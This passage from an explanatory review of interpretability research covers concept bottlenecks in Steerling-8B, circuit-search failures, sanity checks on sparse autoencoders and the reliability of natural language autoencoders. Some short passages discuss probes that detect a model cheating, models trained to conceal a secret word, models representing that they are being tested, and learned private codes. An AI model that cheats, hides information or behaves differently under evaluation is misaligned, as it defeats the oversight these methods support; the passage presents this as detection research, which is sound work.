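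The independence loss measures overlap between the remainder and the named concepts, and lower values are better. It stayed low for most of the main training run, then rose sharply in the final third and peaked at around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to the software masking most of the text by then and replacing fewer of the model's concept estimates with correct values. The loss was 1.907 at the end of that run and 1.546 after the later stage, which added a penalty on this overlap.

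Instruction tuning, which produces the version of the model meant to answer users, raised it to 2.863, the worst of the three results. The paper's text correctly concludes that there is more overlap, but it calls the change a decrease when its table shows an increase. Madsen and colleagues are unsure of the cause, but suggest that a user's message and the reply may have less in common than neighbouring passages of ordinary text, which would make concepts harder to predict.

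Some of the rise in the loss may come from growth in the two parts instead of more overlap, because the published formula also depends on how large they are. If both grew by 17 per cent and the relationship between them stayed the same, the loss would rise by a factor of about 1.85, about the same as the increase after instruction tuning. A correlation would be easier to compare between stages because it doesn't depend on size.

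The loss can also miss overlap, because it detects only linear relationships. If a named concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and an unlabelled one takes the squares of those values, the loss is zero even though the first value determines the second. Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear measure is appropriate because the step from concepts to logits is also linear. That is a reasonable argument that contributions can be separated when they are added up, but it doesn't show that the two parts contain different information.

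These problems also weaken the claim that named and unlabelled concepts separate more cleanly as models grow. Madsen and colleagues fitted two curves to their smaller models to predict Steerling's independence loss before instruction tuning. The curves predicted 2.16 and 0.62, but the actual value was about 1.55.

### What happens before the concept layer

Steerling's explanation begins after 32 ordinary layers, when most of the computation is over, so it covers the last step but not the earlier steps that selected the concepts. Suppose the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the explanation credits a concept for state capitals. That may be correct, but it doesn't show whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step. Attribution graphs could reveal such a step in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

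Ismail and colleagues narrow the gap between a model's explanation and its computation by tracing concepts back to words in the prompt. But their method doesn't reveal the intermediate steps, and two models could use different procedures and get the same scores.

The accuracy of Integrated Gradients depends partly on whether the model was trained on inputs like those the method uses. To make masks familiar to the model, Madsen and colleagues masked words in users' messages as well as in replies during instruction tuning, which the developers of LLaDA had not done. But Integrated Gradients also uses blends of a mask and a real word, and the model was never trained on these.

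If only one word changes at a time, the blends cause little error, because with enough steps the changes along the path add up to the difference between its two ends. If several words change together, the total is still right, but how the method divides it among the words depends on the blends.

Integrated Gradients can credit words differently in two models that give the same output for every combination of words and masks. Let a and b be 1 when two words are present and 0 when a mask replaces them. One model computes a × b and another computes a² × b, so both give 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. But when a and b rise together from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives each word half the credit in the first model, while in the second it gives two-thirds to a and one-third to b. Tests that use only real and masked words couldn't show which division is right. Researchers can avoid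 the problem by masking words and rerunning the model, though this takes more computation.

### Steering as a test of the concepts

Steering provides evidence about the earlier layers that the arithmetic at the end can't provide. To steer Steerling towards a concept, the software adds the concept's embedding to the hidden states at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. Embeddings differ in how strongly they affect the logits, so the software scales each one until its largest direct effect on any token reaches a fixed target.

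Madsen and colleagues tried this on 72 randomly chosen concepts with a late version of the model from the main training run. The model wrote 128 tokens from a fixed prompt. A language model then rated, from 0 to 2, how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well written it was. For comparison, the researchers put the concept's name and description in the prompt instead. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, so it is low if either is low.

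| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the later stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main run, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but produced much worse text. About a third of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength. Adding such a concept's embedding to the hidden states left the model's estimate of that concept near zero.

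This can happen because the model detects a concept with one set of weights and represents its effect on the output with a separate embedding. Nothing in the architecture makes the detector respond to the embedding. The main run had also never included such changes, so the changes didn't meet the validity condition.

Both ratings improved after the later stage trained the model to respond to steering, but the steering exercises were only part of the reason. In a shorter experiment, ordinary further training with extra maths raised the concept rating from 1.072 to 1.208. Adding the steering exercises raised it only to 1.244, but improved the quality rating from 0.989 to 1.139. With the exercises, the model activated the target concept after its embedding was added once.

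The final combined score for steering, 1.148, is almost the same as the 1.156 for prompting, but the prompting score comes from the earlier version of the model. The later stage may have improved the model's response to prompts too, so the comparison doesn't show that steering now works as well as prompting.

Successful steering is also limited evidence of faithfulness, because a concept's embedding directly raises the logits of related words. Adding enough of a sport concept should therefore produce text about sport even if the model normally uses a different computation to write about it. A better test would be to switch off the concept in text where the explanation gives it a large contribution, and check whether the model's use of related words falls by the predicted amount.

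### Leakage

A concept can show leakage and still have exactly the effect that an explanation predicts. Suppose the sports concept has an activation of 0.8 in an article about a women's team and 0.6 in one about a men's team. The concept adds five times its activation to the logit for "she", bringing it to 4.0 in the first article and 3.0 in the second. If the only other option is "he", with a logit of 3.5 in both articles, the probability of "she" is 62 per cent in the first and 38 per cent in the second.

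Lowering the activation labeled "sports" from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the logit for "she" by 1.0, as the explanation predicts, but a reader cannot tell from the label that the activation carries information about gender. Madsen and colleagues therefore classify this problem, called leakage, as a failure of interpretation, not of agreement between the explanation and the model's computation.

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, connects leakage with incomplete lists of concepts. A strict bottleneck assumes that once the concepts are known, the input adds no information about the output. If the list omits something the task requires, as any list probably will for open-ended text, the model either loses that information or passes it through the concepts in a way that makes them harder to interpret.

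Steerling limits each prediction to 32 active named concepts, but a model could in principle still use the choice of concepts as a code for the next token. Choosing 32 concepts from 33,732 can encode about 360 bits of information, even before counting how active each one is, while identifying the next token in Steerling's vocabulary takes only 17 bits.

The best evidence about leakage in this design comes from a comparison of two models with about 1.5 billion weights. Both began training with the correct concepts in place of their own estimates, and the rate of replacement then fell to half in one model and to zero in the other. The two models performed about equally well, but they differed in how well the tokens promoted by each concept matched its name. A language model rated this match from 1 to 5, and the average reached about 3.7 in the model that kept half the replacements but stayed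 near 2.6 in the other.

Leakage would produce this result, since the second model could put more extra information into its estimates. But the experiment didn't measure leakage directly, and the correct labels alone could also explain the better match, because they give each concept's embedding a cleaner signal about which words belong to it.

The full-size model used its own estimates in the last part of training, and its match with the concept names still rose slightly, from 3.73 after the main run to 3.81 after instruction tuning. On the judge's scale, 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 that they mostly do. Guide Labs also reports that Steerling detects named concepts with an AUC of 96.2 per cent, which is the probability that a passage with a given label scores higher than one without it.

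Both results suggest that the names are broadly right, but neither would reveal the leak in the example. The sports concept could still promote words such as "match" and "team", and its activations of 0.8 and 0.6 could both be higher than those for articles about cooking. A direct test would be to try to predict gender from the sports activation alone, using many passages with the same sports label. If the predictions were better than chance, the activation would contain information about gender as well as sports.

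Designers can reduce leakage by training the output step on correct concepts. They can also enlarge the list of concepts, which leaves less information uncovered but gives people more to read, or add unlabelled concepts to carry information that the named ones don't cover.

Steerling combines these approaches. Its independence loss helps only in part, because it adjusts the unlabelled concepts and keeps the named ones fixed. It can stop the unlabelled part from copying the sports concept, but it can't remove gender information from the sports concept itself.

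### Readable circuits that misrepresent the model

OpenAI's weight-sparse models have no layer of named concepts. Their explanations are circuits made of the model's own neurons and connections, but that doesn't guarantee the explanations are faithful. Researchers find a circuit by freezing the rest of the model and searching for a small set of parts that can still do the task. That set could work when everything else is frozen even if the full model does the task differently.

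In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication that tested for this. The researcher trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and looked for the circuits that perform three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as OpenAI had found, but less consistently for punctuation. The circuits also looked readable.

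The researcher then invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95 per cent. The real task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar result. This difference in size is weak evidence that the method can help distinguish real behaviour from invented behaviour. But finding a circuit that does a task well doesn't prove that the model does the task too.

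Some circuits also worked differently from the model they came from. When choosing between "he" and "she", an attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but gave equal weight to every word in the circuit. The circuit succeeded because the remaining values were large at names and close to zero elsewhere. In the task with two names, one node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit, so a person who read only the circuit would describe that node incorrectly.

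The clearest failure involved new sentences. In "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be "her", referring to Rita. The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. In those sentences, a rule that matches the first name's gender and a rule that chooses the opposite of the second name's gender both give the right answer. If both names are female, the second rule wrongly gives "him".

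The full model was right 89 per cent of the time when the genders differed and 81 per cent when they matched, so it can't have been relying mainly on the second rule. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well enough on the original sentences. Many of these circuits gave the right word almost no probability when the genders matched. They had reproduced the model's answers with a rule the model wasn't using, and different runs on the same model led to different rules.

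One cause may be a step that rescales each hidden state to a standard size. Suppose a hidden state has a size of 10, with a component of 1 towards the right word. After the search removes most of the model, the size might be 2 and the component 0.5. Rescaling to 10 turns that 0.5 into 2.5, so the signal becomes stronger than it was in the full model. When the researcher kept the original scaling factors, the circuits had to be much larger. They handled new sentences better in one model but worse in another, so rescaling doesn't explain the whole problem.

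The replication set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set them to their average values. The researcher chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes even for the simple pronoun task. The failures therefore don't show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong. The OpenAI team had also used its bracket circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs, the kind of test that many of the replication's circuits failed. The researcher limited the criticism to the search method and drew no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

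In a comment on the replication, another researcher reported similar problems with a different way of dividing models into parts. When a search can remove many parts at once, it can choose parts whose effects cancel and so reach almost any result with a small circuit. The commenter recommended removing random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts, or the subsets whose removal is most likely to break the explanation. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever of those parts remain.

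## Do after-the-fact explanations reflect how the model computes its output?

Steerling-8B's concepts take part in its computation, even when their names are misleading. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's hidden states, so its features play no part in the model's computation. They may match the units the model computes with, or they may only be a convenient way to rewrite the same numbers. Tools that describe hidden states in words have the same weakness, and fluent writing makes it harder to notice.

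### Comparisons with random networks

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a test of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. A map that shows what the classifier learned should change completely, but some popular methods still highlighted much the same outlines.

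In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the hidden states of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of copies with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random embedding every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

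A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, software marked some tokens in a passage, and a language model used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest model, the trained and random versions got similar scores, while the control did little better than chance. For the smallest models, the trained version scored clearly higher than the random one.

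A random network has learned nothing, but its hidden states still depend on the text. If a token always has the same embedding, random layers turn it into a consistent pattern, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. "Responds to the word *Tuesday*" may then be an accurate description of that feature. Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how many different tokens activated each feature. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, features still responded to only one or a few tokens. The usual score did not detect this difference between the features found in trained and random models.

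Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They used Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and autoencoders with 73,728 features. In one variant, the decoder's feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder stayed random, so the inputs that activated each feature most strongly depended on chance. A "soft-frozen" variant let the decoder directions change but kept their cosine similarity with the random start at 0.8 or above, where 1 means the same direction.

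The table compares these variants with fully trained autoencoders. The last column gives the score that a method with no information would get. The rows differ in autoencoder type and sparsity, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random decoder | Random encoder | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0 |
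| Predicting activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The editing test measures whether one fact can be changed without changing others, for example whether the model can be made to place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Measured from that baseline, a random decoder achieved roughly a third to a half of the trained autoencoder's improvement, and a random encoder slightly more than half.

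Only the soft-frozen variant comes close to full training on most of the tests, and it is much less random than its name suggests, because its features can still change substantially during training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can consist of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. Its similarity to that second direction is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's hidden states, which have 2,304 numbers, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

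The result for concept detection is more damaging, because random directions did as well as learned ones. When an autoencoder has a trained encoder and tens of thousands of features, some of those features will correlate with almost any concept. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But this doesn't show that the trained features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders. They did not test transcoders, which are used to build attribution graphs.

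They also built artificial 100-dimensional hidden states from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so training to reduce that error does little to recover them. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where the feature that matters may be rare.

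### Do different runs find the same features?

If a model has one correct list of features, autoencoders trained from different random starting points should find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same hidden states in the same order. An algorithm then matched features between the two autoencoders to maximize their similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other autoencoder.

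Runs shared 42 per cent of their features in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, and 30 per cent in Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, where the autoencoders were larger. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the most similar feature in another run responded to fragments of words. A single run can therefore miss features that people would recognise. Older autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent between runs than the newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active.

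Training a sparse autoencoder on more data brings its features closer to those of a fully trained version, but the usual measures of quality don't show how much data is needed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a version trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full version, but only 2 per cent of the features in one Gemma autoencoder matched, rising to 29 per cent with 50 million. They also proved that the features will eventually agree if a single set of features minimises the training objective and training finds it. Real autoencoders may not meet either condition.

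Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs on average. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features badly damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions, while removing four times as many unstable ones did much less harm. The unstable features were also active less often, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words.

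Features that don't match across runs can still carry the same information. Suppose one run produces the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another produces (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅔, −⅓). The directions in each set are at right angles to each other, and both sets cover the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none would count as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs covered largely the same space but divided it up differently, much as a rotation can mix size and brightness in an image generator without changing its pictures.

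This defence works better for some uses than for others. The stable features may be enough to capture most of what a layer contributes to the output, but the instability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to conclude that a model has no feature for deception because an autoencoder didn't find one. The encouraging results also come from a small model and a more lenient comparison, which used only decoder directions.

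### Several explanations for one network

Even an autoencoder that always found the same features would leave open what the model does with them. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for their tiny network, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A simplified version shows how incompatible explanations can arise. Suppose two neurons have these activations:

| Inputs | Neuron P | Neuron Q | Output |
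|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To describe the network as a set of logic gates, a researcher has to decide when a neuron counts as on. Thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 give different descriptions, and both fit every row of the table. With a threshold of 0.5, P is on when at least one input is 1, Q is on when at least one input is 0, and the output is 1 when both neurons are on. With a threshold of 1.5, P is on when both inputs are 1, Q is on when both inputs are 0, and the output is 1 when both neurons are off.

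A researcher could distinguish the two thresholds by intervening on P. When only one input is 1, the researcher can change P from 1 to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. With the lower threshold, P was already on, so the output should stay at 1. With the higher threshold, P switches on and the output should fall to 0.

Méloux and colleagues therefore also looked for explanations that pass this kind of test. They took two ways of computing the answer from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that could act as each gate. They found 159 assignments of neuron groups to gates that predicted the result of every such swap, including some for each of the two methods, so the interventions ruled out some explanations but left more than one.

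When the researchers increased the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of logic-gate interpretations of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour of the last few layers. Training on more tasks at once lowered the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

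Having several explanations of the same model need not be too worrying. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. That can be true even if several explanations fit equally well. The difficulty arises when people use an explanation to predict something untested, since explanations that agree on every past test may then make different predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as accounting for every state of the network and giving a causal reason for leaving any part out.

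### Replacing the hidden state

Researchers can also run the model with an autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real hidden state. They usually compare the resulting increase in loss with the increase from replacing the hidden state with zeros. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0 nats, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and reaches 10 with zeros. The increase with the reconstruction is 0.2/8, or 2.5 per cent, of the increase with zeros, so the reconstruction appears to preserve 97.5 per cent of the model's performance.

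That figure makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because the comparison replaces activations with zeros, which severely damages the model. With the scaling exponent of −0.060 that Madsen and colleagues measured for ordinary autoregressive models, a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 nats is equivalent to training with about a fifth of the computation. The lost performance could include the abilities someone wants to explain. The experiments with small amounts of data also showed that an autoencoder can achieve good reconstruction with features that another training run would not find.

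Attribution graphs avoid this loss by including error nodes. With these, a graph reproduces the model's output on its prompt exactly, even when the features are poor, just as Steerling's parts always add up to the hidden state. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the graph is faithful. The share of the output that passes through error nodes is more informative, and so is the replacement model's performance without them. Without error nodes, the replacement model matched the original on only half of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts.

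The best evidence for these graphs comes from changing features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". An arbitrary change of the same size might well have spoiled the answer, but it would be very unlikely to produce the new state's capital. This result supports one step of one explanation, but it doesn't show that the graph is complete, and the published examples were selected from cases where the method worked.

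### Why a probe can find information the model doesn't use

Some practical uses of interpretability need only a probe, not features or graphs, but the model may not use the property that the probe reads. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a for a plural subject and b for text inside quotation marks. If the model computes the logit for "have" as 3a + 0b, a probe can read b perfectly even though changing b would not change the logit.

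Embeddings often contain information the model doesn't use, because each layer adds its output to a running sum. Information stays in that sum unless a later layer cancels it, and training doesn't penalise information that does no harm. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered linguistic information from randomised representations, and others in which probes found properties that the model's embeddings contained but the model didn't use.

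One way to test whether the model uses the direction that a probe reads is to delete that direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Madsen and colleagues accept that this rules out some false discoveries but say that it doesn't fully establish that the model uses the direction. One reason is that features can overlap. If the deleted direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with another feature's direction, deleting it also lowers that feature's reading from 1 to 0.64, and the output may change for that reason instead.

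A correlation may be enough for monitoring. A probe that reliably detects when a model cheats is useful even if the model would cheat in the same way without the signal it reads. But the correlation may break down in new situations, and knowing that the model uses the signal would be a reason to expect the correlation to last.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

An imperfect explanation can still be the best tool for a task, but sparse autoencoders have mostly had disappointing results in the 2025 studies that Korznikov and colleagues cite. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. In a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, asking for a concept in the prompt steered models better than any method that changed their hidden states, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

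Supporters of sparse autoencoders can argue that these comparisons favour simpler methods, because someone has already named the concept and collected examples. Sparse autoencoders are meant for finding things nobody has thought of. A fairer test is to plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to discover it. But in the test with the model that added chocolate to recipes, sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, while natural language autoencoders did.

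*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports another success for the newer tool, this time on models that had learned to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of the altered model and had a natural language autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers had the original model for comparison and the secret was a single word. A company investigating a fault in its own model will often have an earlier version too, but the fault may have developed gradually along with many harmless changes.

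### Do text descriptions report or invent?

When a tool describes hidden states in words, its description may be based only on the text that produced them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving a language model the original text without the hidden states. On some tasks, the hidden states seemed to add nothing, so a good score on those tasks doesn't show that the tool extracts information that isn't available from the text.

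Natural language autoencoders describe a text without seeing it, and they often invent details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four that Anthropic had released for open models. A second language model, given only the descriptions, picked the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. Yet 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One text gave the real name of a singer called Jonn Hart, but its description gave three different wrong names. In retrained versions, unsupported claims and bad writing both became more common as reconstruction improved.

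Some claims marked as unsupported may still be true of the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a line with "rabbit", the word was not yet in the text, so a judge who saw only the text would have marked a correct description of the plan as unsupported. This does not account for the three wrong names given for one singer.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that the training objective depends little on whether the tool's statements are true. The researchers trained a tool for Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, but replaced the descriptions that Claude writes for the first stage of training with deliberate falsehoods. After the second stage, 99.3 per cent of the tool's claims were implausible, yet it scored 0.68 on reconstruction, compared with 0.70 for a tool trained normally. Even in the normal tool, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent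 during the second stage.

One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A version trained only on the part of each description about the last token scored 0.67. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual data. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 did better, though only 24 per cent of its claims about details were plausible, compared with 64 per cent of those about general themes.

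*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by changing each one to a false alternative and rebuilding the hidden state again. This made a noticeable difference for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. The test misses a lot, since a related check detected a topic only 28 per cent of the time when it was known to be present. If this test missed claims at a similar rate, the true share would still be only about 7 per cent.

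In artificial texts with known contents, Dingeto found that the tool's writer and reconstructor had developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. It was as if the writer always wrote "red" for blue and the reconstructor had learned to read it that way. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with the writer, most of these false statements stopped being useful, while the true ones still worked.

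Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies a hidden state, not whether the description is correct. Similarly, the phrase "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest at a party even if he is drinking sparkling water.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective doesn't require descriptions to be faithful, and they don't rely on reconstruction alone. In the conversation where Claude switched to Russian, they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, which supported the early references to Russian in the descriptions. They also rewrote safety tests to be more realistic, and the descriptions then referred to testing less often, as they should if they reflect the model's internal representation of being tested.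 Such checks give much stronger support to a theme that recurs across descriptions than to any single sentence in them.

Dingeto's remedy is to change the model under study. During training, small added classifiers have to predict chosen facts from the hidden states, which keeps those facts easy to read. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, this raised the loss by about 0.01 nats. A separate probe then ranked a true claim above a false one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without the change. New description tools still stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time, so the probe remained more reliable. The method also works only for facts chosen before training, which removes one of the main advantages of explaining a model afterwards.
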